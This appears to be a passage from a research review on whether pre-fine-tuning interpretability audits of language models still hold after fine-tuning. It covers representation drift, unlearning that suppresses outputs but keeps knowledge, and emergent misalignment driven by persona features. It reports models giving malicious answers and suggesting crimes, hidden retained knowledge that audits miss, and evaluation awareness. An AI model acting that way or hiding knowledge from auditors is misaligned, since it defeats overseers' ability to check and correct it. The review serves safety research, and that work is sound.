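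They also used a similarity score much like CKA, and the results depended heavily on the task. The sentence-judging model's similarity to the original was still 0.84 at its second-to-last layer. The question-answering model stayed close to the original up to layer 7 and then diverged sharply, while the grammar model began to diverge at layer 4 or 5. Freezing layers during fine-tuning gave similar results. Accuracy at judging sentences did not drop much unless they froze the last two layers, so that task hardly needed changes in the earlier ones.

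During fine-tuning, the activations changed much more for text like the fine-tuning data than for ordinary Wikipedia sentences. *A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT* (Zhou and Srikumar, 2021) found that fine-tuning largely preserved the spatial arrangement of examples while moving those with different labels further apart.

In vision transformers, which process images as sequences of patches, the stability of early layers during fine-tuning depended on how it was measured. In *What Happens During Finetuning of Vision Transformers*, Merlin, Nanda and colleagues (2023) studied invariances, which are changes to an image that leave a layer's activations almost the same. They altered images in ways that barely changed a layer's activations in the pretrained model, then measured whether the same alterations changed that layer's activations in the fine-tuned model.

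When Merlin and colleagues fine-tuned a 12-layer model to classify a new set of images, CKA showed almost no change in the early layers. But the very first layers gained and lost invariances about as much as the last ones. They suggest that the early layers had to adapt to a different kind of image. Some invariances also moved to earlier layers, with those of layers 6 to 12 in the pretrained model best matching those of layers 4 to 8 in the fine-tuned one. An auditor who checks layer 10 again after fine-tuning could therefore conclude that a property has disappeared when it has moved a few layers earlier.

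*Layer-Wise Evolution of Representations in Fine-Tuned Transformers* (Nadipalli, 2025) reports that average activations in BERT's early layers hardly changed during fine-tuning, yet sparse autoencoder features at layer 3 shifted towards words such as "cast" and "plot" after training on film reviews. This is weak evidence that fine-tuning changed the features, because the study interpreted only three features for each layer and dataset, and separately trained autoencoders can differ even when the model hasn't changed.

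### Change and importance in larger language models

Li and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights of four language models, with 124 million to 7 billion weights each, on sentiment classification, question answering and translation. CKA changed most in roughly the last tenth of the layers. This fits the older results on BERT and on the digit networks of Erhan and colleagues, where the top layer's pictures changed most.

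The layers that changed most often differed from the ones that mattered most to the answers. Changes in attention patterns were spread fairly widely, while the most important edges clustered in a few layers. Li and colleagues conclude that the size of a change is only weakly related to its causal importance. An auditor who rechecks only the most altered layers could therefore miss the ones that drive the behaviour. However, the importance scores come from the fine-tuned models, so they don't show whether the same components were important before fine-tuning.

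Fine-tuning changed attention patterns far more in a Llama model with 1 billion weights than in one with 7 billion. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that larger models need less adjustment. That could be true, but the two models belong to different generations, and on most of the tasks the smaller one was trained for more passes through the data.

### Semantic roles: present before, reorganised afterwards

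Griffiths and Musolesi (2026), in *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*, asked whether models learn during pretraining, or only during fine-tuning, to identify who did what to whom. They trained four small transformers on Wikipedia text and tested them on questions such as "Who took a walk?", whose answers appear in a given sentence. The score measures the overlap between the predicted and correct words.

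For each size they compared a fully fine-tuned model with one whose pretrained layers stayed frozen, so that only the word embeddings and the output layer could learn. As a baseline, they froze a model whose layers had random weights. In the largest size, with 57 million weights outside the embeddings, the scores were:

- 26.1% with frozen random layers
- 44.7% with frozen pretrained layers
- 65.8% with full fine-tuning

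Pretraining therefore accounts for 18.6 of the 39.7 points gained over the random baseline, or 47%. In the smallest model it accounts for 60%. The share falls as models get larger because full fine-tuning improves faster than the frozen model does.

Full fine-tuning also reorganised the deep layers heavily. Their CKA with the pretrained model fell to between 0.25 and 0.49, while the early layers stayed stable. The pretrained models already contained some of the information, since linear probes on them scored 10% to 26%. These probes had only 500 training examples, and their scores aren't directly comparable with the ones above, but they show that the trainable embeddings didn't supply everything. An audit before fine-tuning would have found semantic roles in these models but given a poor idea of how the fine-tuned models represent them.

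The researchers also disabled neurons that responded to the person or thing performing an action, then fine-tuned the models. The score on questions about the performer fell by 2.9 points in the smallest model but rose by 14.4 in the largest, so neurons that looked dedicated to a role were apparently hindering it. Each figure comes from a single run, but in repeated runs on two families of public models, the neurons also became less important as model size increased.

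### Features that matter to the new task change more

Chemistry is a useful test case because chemists already know which features should matter. Karnysheva, Klakow and Lee (2026), in *Probing Chemical Language Models*, studied eight models trained on molecules written as text. They probed the models for 78 substructures, such as rings and acid groups, then fine-tuned the models to predict how readily a molecule dissolves in fat or in water. Their fine-tuning analysis excluded substructures that were too rare in the data, which left 60 for the fat task and 39 for the water task.

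Fine-tuning changed the probe scores less than pretraining had, and mostly in the upper layers. On average, scores changed more for the substructures that chemists consider relevant to the task than for the others. For example, carboxylic acids, which make molecules less soluble in fat, became easier to detect in almost all the models after fine-tuning to predict fat solubility. In models fine-tuned from random weights, the upper layers mostly became worse at encoding substructures, so pretraining seems to make these features more robust.

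The changes may be small partly because the datasets were small, with only 4,200 and 1,127 molecules. The difference between relevant and irrelevant features is more informative, and it complicates safety audits because a developer who fine-tunes a model to refuse harmful requests is probably training on the features an auditor most wants to track.

### Why fine-tuning distorts features

Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, explain mathematically why activations change more for some inputs than for others. They analyse a network with two layers and no nonlinear functions. A table of weights B turns an input x into features Bx, and the output layer v combines the features into an answer, v · Bx. If the correct answer is y, the error is r = v · Bx − y. Training to reduce r² changes the weights at each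 step by

change in B = −2η r v xᵀ

change in v = −2η r Bx

where η is the size of the step. Now take a direction u at right angles to every input in the fine-tuning data, so that xᵀu = 0. The network's features for u are Bu, and

change in Bu = −2η r v (xᵀu) = 0

The features Bu do not change during fine-tuning, however long it lasts. But the output layer v keeps changing, and the network uses the same v to turn Bu into an answer.

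A two-dimensional example shows the damage. Suppose the correct answer is always 2x₁ + 2x₂, and the pretrained weights are B = (1, 1), which give the single feature x₁ + x₂. This feature is perfect because the output layer only needs to multiply it by 2. The fine-tuning data contain one input, (1, 0), with the answer 2. The new output layer starts at v = 0.

Linear probing trains only the output layer. It finds v = 2, which gives the right answer for (1, 0) and for (0, 1), which was not in the training data.

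Full fine-tuning changes v and b₁, the first entry of B, together. With η = 0.1, v rises to 0.4 on the first step and 0.72 on the second, when b₁ also rises from 1 to 1.128. The second entry, b₂, stays at 1 because x₂ is always 0. If the steps are very small, v² − b₁² stays at −1 and training ends when v × b₁ = 2, so b₁ ≈ 1.60 and v ≈ 1.25. The output for (1, 0) is now correct, but the output for (0, 1) is 1.25 instead of 2.

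An auditor who recorded the feature for (0, 1) before and after fine-tuning would get exactly the same value. The answer is wrong because part of the adjustment went into b₁ instead of v, leaving v too small for the unchanged feature.

### Training the output layer first

Kumar and colleagues' remedy is to do linear probing before full fine-tuning. In the example, fine-tuning would start at v = 2, where the error is already zero, so nothing would change. Real pretrained features are imperfect, so fine-tuning can still improve them, but they need to move much less when v starts at a good value.

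The three methods were compared on image classification, using six test sets that resembled the training data and ten that differed from it. For example, one model was trained to classify satellite images from North America and then tested on images from Africa and Europe.

| Method | Average accuracy on familiar data | Average accuracy on shifted data |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probing | 82.9% | 66.2% |
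| Full fine-tuning | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Linear probing, then full fine-tuning | 85.7% | 68.9% |

Some differences were much larger than the averages. When models trained on sketches had to classify photographs, clip art and paintings, full fine-tuning reached 55.5% accuracy and linear probing 79.7%. Full fine-tuning still averaged only 61.3%, compared with 67.1% for linear probing, when the researchers stopped training early and used the shifted data to choose the stopping point and learning rate.

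The result depends on good pretrained features and a large shift from the training data. Full fine-tuning did better than linear probing on shifted data when the new images closely resembled the training images, or when the pretrained model was weaker.

Measurements inside the networks only partly support the theory. On a set of animal photographs, features moved by an average of 0.0188 for familiar images and 0.0167 for shifted ones. Features moved less for shifted images, as the theory predicts, but only 11% less, whereas in the idealised case they would not have moved at all. Probing before fine-tuning had a much clearer effect, cutting the movement to less than a tenth for both kinds of image.

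### How far this applies to later models

Merchant and colleagues had already seen the predicted pattern in BERT, where activations changed less for text unlike the fine-tuning data. Li and colleagues found that fine-tuning language models on one task generally made them worse at a different one. Freezing the important components that the two tasks shared made performance on the other task 2% to 84% better than after ordinary fine-tuning. This supports the general idea that preserving pretrained parts helps outside the fine-tuning data, but it doesn't test Kumar and colleagues' explanation.

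The theory probably overstates the problem for language models that become assistants. In the theory, a new, untrained output layer causes most of the distortion. Post-training normally keeps the output layer that already predicts tokens, which is closer to starting fine-tuning after linear probing. But post-training data are varied enough to affect nearly every direction in a layer at least slightly, so an auditor can't count on any feature staying exactly the same.

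### What an earlier audit is most likely still to describe

An audit's findings are most likely to hold after fine-tuning if they concern general properties of the input, such as parts of speech, in early and middle layers. They are even more likely to hold for inputs unlike the fine-tuning data, but a retrained output layer is also most likely to give wrong answers on those inputs.

How far up the network an audit remains useful depends partly on the fine-tuning task. Training BERT to judge pairs of sentences left most of its layers largely unchanged, while training it to analyse grammar changed more than half of them. Merlin and colleagues' vision transformers were pretrained to classify images, and fine-tuning them to reconstruct images changed every layer more than fine-tuning them to classify. Odonnat and colleagues suggest placing probes 60% of the way through the network, which is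 about layer 7 in BERT. That layer stayed close to the original after fine-tuning for question answering, but not after fine-tuning for grammar.

Findings about the last tenth of the layers, or about features that the fine-tuning directly targets, are the least likely to hold after fine-tuning. Those features probably include refusal and harmfulness when a model is being fine-tuned into an assistant. The evidence here is indirect, because these experiments mostly trained models on one narrow task at a time and didn't use preference training or reinforcement learning.

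An auditor can reduce the uncertainty by saving the test inputs and the original probes, then using those inputs to test both the original probes and newly trained ones on the fine-tuned model. If only the original probe fails, the feature is still readable but its direction has changed. If the new probe fails too, the auditor should try neighbouring layers before concluding that the feature is gone.

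## When fine-tuning suppresses a behaviour, does the representation behind it disappear?

A network can stop giving certain answers soon after fine-tuning starts but keep the features behind them for much longer. An auditor who found a feature in the base model should therefore not assume that it disappeared when the behaviour stopped. Even if the feature is still there, it is weak evidence of how the fine-tuned model will answer, since the readout may have changed.

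### Early evidence from image classifiers

In continual learning, a network learns one task after another, and researchers usually count a drop in accuracy on an old task as forgetting. Davari, Asadi and colleagues (2022), in *Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning*, pointed out that accuracy can collapse without any loss of knowledge. For example, the features that feed the output layer can change places, which lowers accuracy even though all the features are still there. They therefore trained a new probe on the changed network and measured "representation forgetting", the fall in probe accuracy on the old task.

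In one test, a network learned half the classes in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, and then the other half. Its accuracy on the first half fell from 85% to about 64%, but the accuracy of a probe on the last block of layers fell only 5.7 points. A probe one block earlier lost 1.1 points, although other researchers had measured a CKA similarity of just 0.31 there, which looks like drastic change.

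The new probe may overstate how much the network retained from the first task. Both tasks consist of photographs, so training on the second can produce features that also help with the first. With one training method, probe accuracy on the first of many tasks even rose as the network trained on later ones. A stricter test requires researchers to know exactly what the network should have forgotten.

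### A grammar with half its rules deleted

In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) built such a case from an artificial grammar. Each sequence starts as one of 24 symbols. Rules replace that symbol with a pair of symbols, then replace each of those with a pair, and so on for four rounds. The resulting 16 symbols are the tokens the model sees. In the main experiment, each symbol has six possible pairs at every level, which are synonyms because they all stand for the same symbol. No pair stands for two different symbols, so anyone who knows the rules can work back from the tokens to a single tree. The grammar allows about 11 trillion sequences.

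The researchers trained a transformer with 12.6 million weights to predict the next token in these sequences. They then deleted three of the six rules for every symbol at every level, and continued the same training on sequences that used only the remaining rules. This further training did not directly penalise the deleted rules or introduce new ones.

To measure generation, they had the model write sequences, reconstructed the trees, and counted how often it used a deleted rule. Under the original grammar this happens half the time. To measure representation, they took a sequence x written with kept rules and made a copy, Rx, in which one hidden symbol used a deleted synonym. They compared the final layer's activations for the two near the end of the sequence:

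q = average of ĥ(x) · ĥ(Rx) / d

Here ĥ is the rescaled list of activations and d is its length. If the model still treats the two synonyms as equivalent, q is close to 1. If it treats the deleted pair as a different symbol, q falls to the value the researchers measured when they changed the symbol.

The use of deleted rules fell from one half to nearly zero at every level, starting with the rules closest to the tokens. But q stayed close to 1 and started to fall only after orders of magnitude more steps. During that time the model rarely generated sequences with the deleted rules, but when they appeared earlier in a sequence, it still predicted a permitted last token almost as well as possible. This ability declined at about the time q fell.

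A linear probe gave the same result. It was a stricter test than Davari and colleagues' probe because Luo and colleagues trained it only on symbols written with kept rules and tested it on symbols written with deleted ones, so it could not learn the deleted rules from its training data.

### How long each kind of forgetting takes

The two times depend differently on the training settings:

time to suppress generation ∝ K^(ℓ/2) / η

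time to lose the representation ∝ 1 / η²

K is the number of rules kept per symbol, ℓ is the level of the rule counted upwards from the tokens, η is the learning rate, and ∝ means "is proportional to". With three kept rules, K^(ℓ/2) is 1.7 at level 1 and 9 at level 4, so suppression takes about five times as long at the top of the tree as at the bottom. Keeping six rules instead of three would double the time at level 2 and quadruple it at level 4.

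Suppose that, at some learning rate, fine-tuning takes 1,000 steps to suppress a behaviour and 100,000 steps to remove the representation behind it. Halving the rate raises the number of steps to 2,000 for suppression and 400,000 for removal. A developer who halves the learning rate and trains for twice as many steps therefore gets the same suppression but makes only half as much progress towards removing the representation.

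The factor K^(ℓ/2) comes from the strength of the training signal. Early in fine-tuning, the signal on an output is roughly the difference between its old and new probabilities, which shrinks as 1/K^(ℓ/2). This argument is sound only for the lowest level. In a simplified model whose features could not adapt, suppression took the right time at level 1 but too long at higher levels. It is still an open problem why the formula also fits those levels.

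The dependence on the learning rate comes from the difference between steady and random movement. Luo and colleagues trained with Adam, a standard method that changes a weight by about the learning rate, η, at each step. If the changes all point the same way, the weight moves ηt in t steps. If their directions are random, they mostly cancel out, and the weight typically moves η√t. When η is 0.001, moving a weight by 0.1 takes 100 steady steps or 10,000 random ones. Halving η to 0.0005 raises these numbers to 200 and 40,000.

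Suppression follows the first pattern and loss of the representation follows the second. Luo and colleagues conclude that random differences between batches of training data slowly degrade the representation of a deleted rule, and that fine-tuning neither targets nor preserves it. Late in training, the weights' distance from their pretrained values grew as √t, which supports this conclusion. They also changed the training loss so that it stopped lowering the probability of tokens that were already very unlikely. The use of deleted rules then levelled off, but the representation decayed on the same schedule as before.

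Common training settings can change that schedule. Weight decay shrinks the weights slightly at every step and acts over roughly 1/(ηλ) steps, where η is the learning rate and λ is the strength of the decay. With η = 0.0001 and λ = 0.1, this is 100,000 steps. When weight decay acted faster than the noise would have erased the representation, the model lost the representation sooner. Pulling the weights towards their pretrained values delayed its disappearance, and a strong pull prevented it for the whole run. Neither setting changed how quickly the model stopped using the deleted rules, so an auditor who tests only the model's outputs would miss these effects.

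### The same experiment with French

Luo and colleagues repeated the test on a model with 34 million weights. They pretrained it on documents that switched at random between English and French sentences, then fine-tuned it on English alone. French almost vanished from its output well before step 100, but its activations for real French sentences did not become more like those for the same sentences with the words shuffled until after about step 100. When they resumed bilingual training from step 100, French came back almost immediately. When they resumed it from step 1,000 or later, the model took almost as long to relearn French as a model that had never seen French took to learn it. English and Turkish gave similar results.

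The events happened in the same order as in the grammar experiment, but the gap between them was much shorter. The one hundred steps covered only 3.3 million tokens, far fewer than are used to post-train a typical assistant. But few developers remove a whole language from their data, and even a little French might have preserved the representation.

Two larger models for writing code, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights, showed the separation only in some cases after fine-tuning on a single formatting style. Luo and colleagues still call the separation a general phenomenon of fine-tuning with natural language, which is more than these results support. They also did not test preference training or reinforcement learning.

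### When the feature stays and the answers change

In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock studied six base models with 4 to 12 billion weights and the assistants made from them. One task was to judge whether a German text was written by a person or an AI. The texts were chat messages, newspaper articles and textbook summaries. For each one, the model's score was log P("AI") − log P("human"), and Laubrock summarised the scores as

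d′ = √2 × z(AUROC)

where z converts a probability into a position on the standard bell curve. Guessing gives a d′ of 0, and an AUROC of 0.76 gives a d′ of about 1. If d′ is negative, the model tends to score human texts as more AI-like than AI texts. A model that answers "human" every time can still have a high d′ if it is less sure about the AI texts.

Linear probes separated the two kinds of text well, with a median d′ of 1.35 for chats and 3.70 for textbook summaries. The d′ of the models' own answers was often near or below 0. Post-training lowered it by an average of 0.34, comparable to an AUROC falling from 0.50 to 0.41. The average fell in all six families, though only slightly in two. The result was sensitive to prompt wording, with only 8 of 18 comparisons between base and final models showing a decline for all three versions. In most conditions the model gave nearly every text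 the same answer, so the decline is mainly in how it ranked the texts.

On a second task, post-training had the opposite effect. The models judged negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." Probes separated true statements from false ones perfectly in every base model, but the Apertus 1.5 base model's answers had a d′ of −0.88. SFT raised this to 4.54, the highest value the test allowed. OLMo 2 improved from 0.80 to 3.10 over all of post-training. The Qwen3 and OLMo 3 base models already answered perfectly.

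A probe that seems to find a general "truth" direction may have learned something else. Laubrock trained probes on plain statements pairing a city with a country and tested them on negated ones. In the OLMo 2 and Apertus base models, the probes ranked false negated statements above true ones, probably because they had learned whether the city and country belong together. Probes trained the same way after SFT ranked the negated statements correctly.

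### Moving a probe from the base model to the assistant

Laubrock also tested whether a probe trained on the base model still works on the final one, and the reverse. For authorship probes that read activations at the tokens of the text itself, the average loss in d′ was at most 0.15 at any depth, but at the last token of the prompt, where the model forms its answer, it reached 0.7 to 1.9 in the upper third of the network.

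The small loss on the text tokens is partly a ceiling effect, since many of the probes for newspaper articles and textbook summaries already had the highest d′ the test could measure. The chats are more informative because their scores were lower, and even there no model lost more than 0.16. An auditor who wants to reuse a probe after post-training should therefore train it on the input tokens rather than the last token.

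### Where the change was

To locate the change, Laubrock first stitched the lower layers of one checkpoint to the upper layers of another. On textbook summaries, the Apertus base model had a d′ of 0.43 and the SFT model −0.04. Combining the base model's first eight layers with the SFT model's other 24 gave a d′ of 0.59, and the reverse combination gave −0.50. The change therefore depended heavily on weights in the early layers, even though fine-tuning usually alters activations most in the late ones. Both combinations fell outside the range of the two original models, so stitching itself can affect d′. The method shows which weights are enough to produce the change, but not where the network computes it.

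In the second method, Laubrock ran both checkpoints on the same prompt and, at one layer, replaced one model's activations at chosen tokens with the other's. At layer 16 of Apertus, replacing the SFT model's activations for the text with the base model's hardly changed its judgments. Replacing those for the question and answer cue after the text raised d′ to 0.41, almost the base model's level. By the middle of the network, the two checkpoints represented the text in much the same way but used it differently.

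This was not true of every layer or task. In Apertus, activations for the text carried part of the change up to layer 12. For negated statements in OLMo 2, the SFT model's layer 12 activations for the statement transferred 82% of the improvement to the base model, so fine-tuning had changed how the model represented the statement itself.

### What 2,000 labelled examples did

Laubrock then fine-tuned the OLMo 2 base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations and about 2,000 authorship judgments of news texts. The labels were correct in one version and random in another. The table shows the d′ of the resulting answers.

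| Test texts | Random labels | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|
| News like the training texts | 0.13 | 4.28 |
| Local newspaper articles | −0.06 | 2.18 |
| Textbook summaries | 0.03 | 1.39 |
| Short chats | −0.21 | −0.58 |

Fine-tuning on correctly labelled news made the model worse at judging chats, because the signs of AI writing differ between the two. Probes trained on chats still separated AI-written from human-written chats about as well as before, so the model had not lost the information it needed. Laubrock also trained a probe on news in the base model and applied it to the chats. It tended to rate human-written chats as more AI-like than AI-written ones (d′ = −0.44), and its scores had a rank correlation of 0.68 with the fine-tuned model's answers. When the fine-tuning used random labels, the correlation was 0.04. Fine-tuning on correct labels had taught the model to use an existing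 feature on texts where it was misleading.

The experiment doesn't explain why ordinary post-training made authorship judgments worse. Fine-tuning on the conversations alone did not reproduce that decline. A search of the SFT data for OLMo 2 and Apertus found thousands of requests to judge whether a statement was true and none to judge authorship. This fits the idea that post-training improves the judgments it includes, but it is only a correlation.

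Two tasks are also a narrow basis for conclusions about safety features. Simple word counts separated human from AI texts as well as the probes did, so authorship is a fairly superficial property. A feature such as an intention to deceive may behave differently.

### Does unlearning remove knowledge?

Unlearning is fine-tuning that aims to remove specific knowledge, such as private information or instructions for making weapons. Ideally, the resulting model would be indistinguishable from one that never saw the data. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, distinguishes methods that remove the knowledge from those that weaken its representation and those that only suppress outputs. It puts most gradient-based methods in the last group.

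A model's outputs alone cannot show whether a representation has disappeared. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) proves that a model's activations can retain information that is completely absent from its outputs. Softmax depends only on the differences between token scores, so scores of 3 and 1 give the same probabilities as 13 and 11. If moving the activations along some direction raises every token's score equally, they can carry any amount of information along that direction without affecting the output. As in the earlier example of feature distortion, the output layer determines whether an intact feature affects the answer.

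To test whether unlearned models still held information they should have forgotten, researchers trained a new output layer on the activations at each depth, using 80% of that material, and tested it on the rest. On three benchmarks, the new layers usually recovered more than the model's own output revealed. For one question about a news story, the unlearned models gave various wrong years, but the new layers gave the right one, 2005. For one of the unlearning methods, earlier linear probes had missed much of this information.

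However, such an output layer is a very large probe, with about 131 million weights for Llama 2 7B, so its score needs to be compared with that of the same layer on a model that never saw the data.

Retraining tests need the same comparison. Reisizadeh and colleagues took models that had been trained to forget a set of news articles and fine-tuned them for 75 steps on a small part of that set. With one unlearning method, a score for reproducing the articles' text rose from 0.3 to 41.5, compared with 56.3 before unlearning. With another, it reached 73.2, which is above the original score, so the 75 steps must also have taught the model something new. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026), a benchmark for models that handle both text and images, therefore counts recovery as evidence of remaining knowledge only if it is faster than learning by a model that never had the data. Slow recovery doesn't prove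 removal either. In Luo and colleagues' grammar experiment, relearning began to take longer while the representation was still intact, because the training had to undo stronger suppression.

Some tests recover forgotten knowledge without teaching it again. *Forgetting That Sticks* (2026) reports that storing the weights at lower precision brought back some of this knowledge for every gradient-based unlearning method tested. Unlearning often changes weights only slightly, and rounding can cancel the change, as when a weight moves from 0.52 to 0.54 and both values round to 0.5. In *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026), shifting activations in the middle and later layers restored over half of the lost performance on the forgotten English questions. The researchers calculated the shift from other facts, so the answers must have come from the model.

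The most direct measurement comes from Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*. They use the original model, the unlearned model and a third model that never saw the data. At each layer, they replace the original model's activations with those of another model and record how far the log-probability of the correct answer drops. If D₁ is the drop with the third model's activations and D₂ is the drop with the unlearned model's, then

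erasure = D₂ / D₁, limited to between 0 and 1

In one example, D₁ was 1.30 at layer 13 and D₂ was 0.30, so unlearning had removed only 23% (D₂/D₁) of what the layer contributed. The logit lens estimate for the same layer was 100%, because unlearning had moved the information to directions the lens does not detect. The overall score averages the D₂/D₁ ratios across layers, weighted by D₁.

The researchers applied the new score to 150 versions of a model with 1 billion weights, made using eight methods for unlearning facts about invented authors. The best version from each method scored between 0.25 and 0.87. The lowest score came from training the model to reply "I don't know". One such model scored 0.62 on yes-or-no questions but below 0.05 on names, titles and other facts. The new score also distinguished models that had learned the facts from those that had not, with an AUROC of 0.971,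 compared with 0.648 for CKA.

A score of 1 doesn't necessarily mean the fact was removed cleanly. The score is capped at 1, so a representation damaged beyond use can score the same as one that never contained the fact. *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (2026) cites evidence that some apparently successful methods destroy representations, while others leave them close to the original. An auditor therefore also has to check that the model still works normally on everything else. An organisation that downloads a model after someone has tried to train out a harmful behaviour can't conclude from harmless answers alone that the model has lost the knowledge behind it.

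## Does an audit before fine-tuning forecast what fine-tuning will produce?

An audit before fine-tuning could support three claims. The first is that a feature already exists in the model. The second is that the fine-tuned model will use this feature to produce some behaviour. The third, and most useful, is that a measurement from the audit predicts what fine-tuning will produce.

Researchers have found several safety-related features in models before fine-tuning and shown that some fine-tuned models use them. The evidence that an audit can predict the results of fine-tuning is much weaker. Average readings can differ between groups of models that later respond differently to the same training, but none of these studies shows that an auditor can use a reading to predict how a particular model will respond.

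### Narrow training with broad effects

Emergent misalignment is a useful test case because its effects are hard to guess from the fine-tuning data. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, in 20% of samples on eight selected questions and 6% on a broader set of 48. When the training data presented the same kind of code as material for a security course, the effect largely disappeared, so the model had apparently learned something about the intention behind the code as well as the code itself.

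*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports the same effect in models trained on incorrect advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. For example, GPT-4o trained on bad car advice suggested crimes to a user who needed money quickly. A version of GPT-4o without safety training was about equally susceptible.

Reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers also caused emergent misalignment. Reward scores contain far less information than thousands of written examples, so Wang and colleagues suspected that the training draws on something the model already represents.

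### Finding the persona features

To find out what fine-tuning had changed, Wang and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on text from GPT-4o's pretraining data. They ran 44 test questions through the model before and after harmful fine-tuning and picked the 1,000 features whose activation had risen most. They then added each one to the original model's activations and kept the ten that most strongly produced misaligned answers.

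The most effective feature was the "toxic persona" one, which is active on speech by morally questionable characters in pretraining text. Adding it to the original GPT-4o caused misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed such answers. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns many kinds of character during pretraining, and that fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens a character who would give such advice, along with that character's other habits.

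This is good evidence that the feature existed before the harmful fine-tuning and that the fine-tuned models used it. But Wang and colleagues had to use the fine-tuned models to find which ten of the 2.1 million features mattered. An auditor with only the original model would have found a feature for villains' speech, which is unremarkable in a model trained on a lot of fiction.

The feature's activation rose when only 5% of the fine-tuning data was incorrect, although the model still scored 0% on the misalignment test. Misalignment appeared when 25% of the health data or 75% of the code was incorrect. This early warning could help a developer catch a bad dataset, but only after fine-tuning a model on it.

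*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) repeated the analysis on four open-weight models. Up to 62% of Gemma 3 27B's answers were misaligned when a single feature was added, compared with at most 35% after harmful fine-tuning. Features chosen at random from the same lists of most-changed features had almost no effect.

Two of their results make forecasting from features harder. The features that changed most during fine-tuning did not have the strongest effects when added. In two of the models, subtracting the feature that was most effective at causing misalignment did not reliably remove the misalignment. A feature that can produce a behaviour may therefore not be the one that causes it in a fine-tuned model.

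Vetter and colleagues also searched a million web documents for those that most activated the harmful features, and found stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these documents did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, but fine-tuning on artificial questions and answers based on the same content did. An auditor who knew about the features and the subject of the fine-tuning data could still have made the wrong forecast.

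### Directions chosen before the harmful training

Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, fixed the directions before any harmful fine-tuning to avoid choosing features in hindsight. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct first wrote an answer under neutral instructions. Nadaf then ran that answer through the model twice, once after instructions describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after instructions describing the same speaker as carefully cautious. The words of the answer were identical, so the difference in activations came from the description of the speaker.

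For each of four subjects, including code and sports, Nadaf kept the four directions that accounted for most of this difference. These directions span a small subspace of the activations. The overlap between the subspaces for two subjects is

overlap = ¼ Σᵢ Σⱼ (uᵢ · vⱼ)²

where the uᵢ are the four directions for one subject and the vⱼ are those for the other, each with length 1. The overlap is 1 if the two subspaces are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. It averaged 0.513, while random subspaces of this size would score about 0.0008. The model therefore represents a reckless speaker in a similar way across unrelated subjects. Most of what the subjects shared also lay outside the equivalent directions for writing style, such as formal or casual.

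Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on bad advice, and 27.7% of its answers to other questions were misaligned. Deleting the subspace from the activations throughout fine-tuning reduced that share to 0.0%, while deleting a random subspace of the same size left it at 27.5%. Adding the subspace to the original model, with no harmful fine-tuning, raised the share of misaligned answers from zero to 0.3%, 5.6%, 19.8% and 45.4% as the strength increased, while adding a random direction had no such effect.

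These results show that something in the subspace can cause broad misalignment, but they have several limits:

- Nadaf tested one model, which had already been through post-training. The subspace existed before the harmful fine-tuning, but it may not exist in the base model.
- Deleting the subspace also prevented the model from learning to give the bad advice. The score for this narrow behaviour fell from 0.902 to 0.000. The deletion may have removed the model's ability to play any bad character, or stopped it learning the lesson at all.
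- A random subspace of the same size usually holds much less of what the activations normally encode. Nadaf did not run a control that matched this.

Deleting the subspace during training tests whether the model needs it to become misaligned. Nadaf also deleted it from a model after harmful fine-tuning, to test whether a misaligned model still depends on it. This removed only 36% of the misalignment (margin of error 17% to 52%). The fine-tuned model does use the subspace, but an auditor who monitored only the subspace could miss other routes to the same behaviour.

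### A forecast from the first training step

Nadaf also tested whether the first step of fine-tuning predicts where the rest will lead. Each of 75 test questions had a misaligned answer and an aligned one, and the margin between them was

M = log P(misaligned answer) − log P(aligned answer)

The forecast for a question is

R = ∇M · u, where u = −sign(∇L)

Here L is the loss on the fine-tuning data. ∇L and ∇M list how much the loss and the margin would change if each weight increased slightly. Adam, the training method, moves every weight by the same amount on its first step, in the direction that lowers the loss, so only the signs in ∇L matter. If R is positive, the first step makes the misaligned answer more likely relative to the aligned one.

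Suppose a model has two weights, with ∇L = (0.3, −0.02) and ∇M = (0.5, 0.8). The first step goes in the direction u = (−1, 1), so R = −0.5 + 0.8 = 0.3. Because R is positive, the step raises the margin.

The correlation between R and the actual change in each question's margin was 0.77 to 0.80, even after 375 steps. However, computing R requires the fine-tuning data, so an auditor who doesn't know how somebody will later train the model can't use it. R also mostly predicts which questions have margins that move easily. Its values for insecure code and for the same code with an educational purpose had a correlation of 0.99 across questions.

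The forecast is much less useful for comparing datasets. R was higher for insecure code than for its educational version on 69% of questions, but the average difference was only about 7% of what the two had in common. After adjustment for gradient size, ordinary harmless chat scored higher than insecure code, so a developer using this score to choose between datasets would have rejected the chat first.

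The model's final answers didn't match the forecast either. After fine-tuning on insecure code, 1.8% to 5.2% of answers were misaligned, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% after fine-tuning on the educational version. Betley and colleagues had found the reverse in GPT-4o, so Nadaf's small fine-tuning runs may be a poor test of the forecast.

### Evaluation awareness from base model to assistant

The persona studies started from models that had already been post-trained. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* also covers base models, because the developers of OLMo 3 published a checkpoint for each training stage. The researchers took 16 pairs of similar prompts, one suggesting a real user and the other a test, and averaged the differences in activations to get a direction. They then checked whether this direction separated real chats from the questions in an honesty benchmark.

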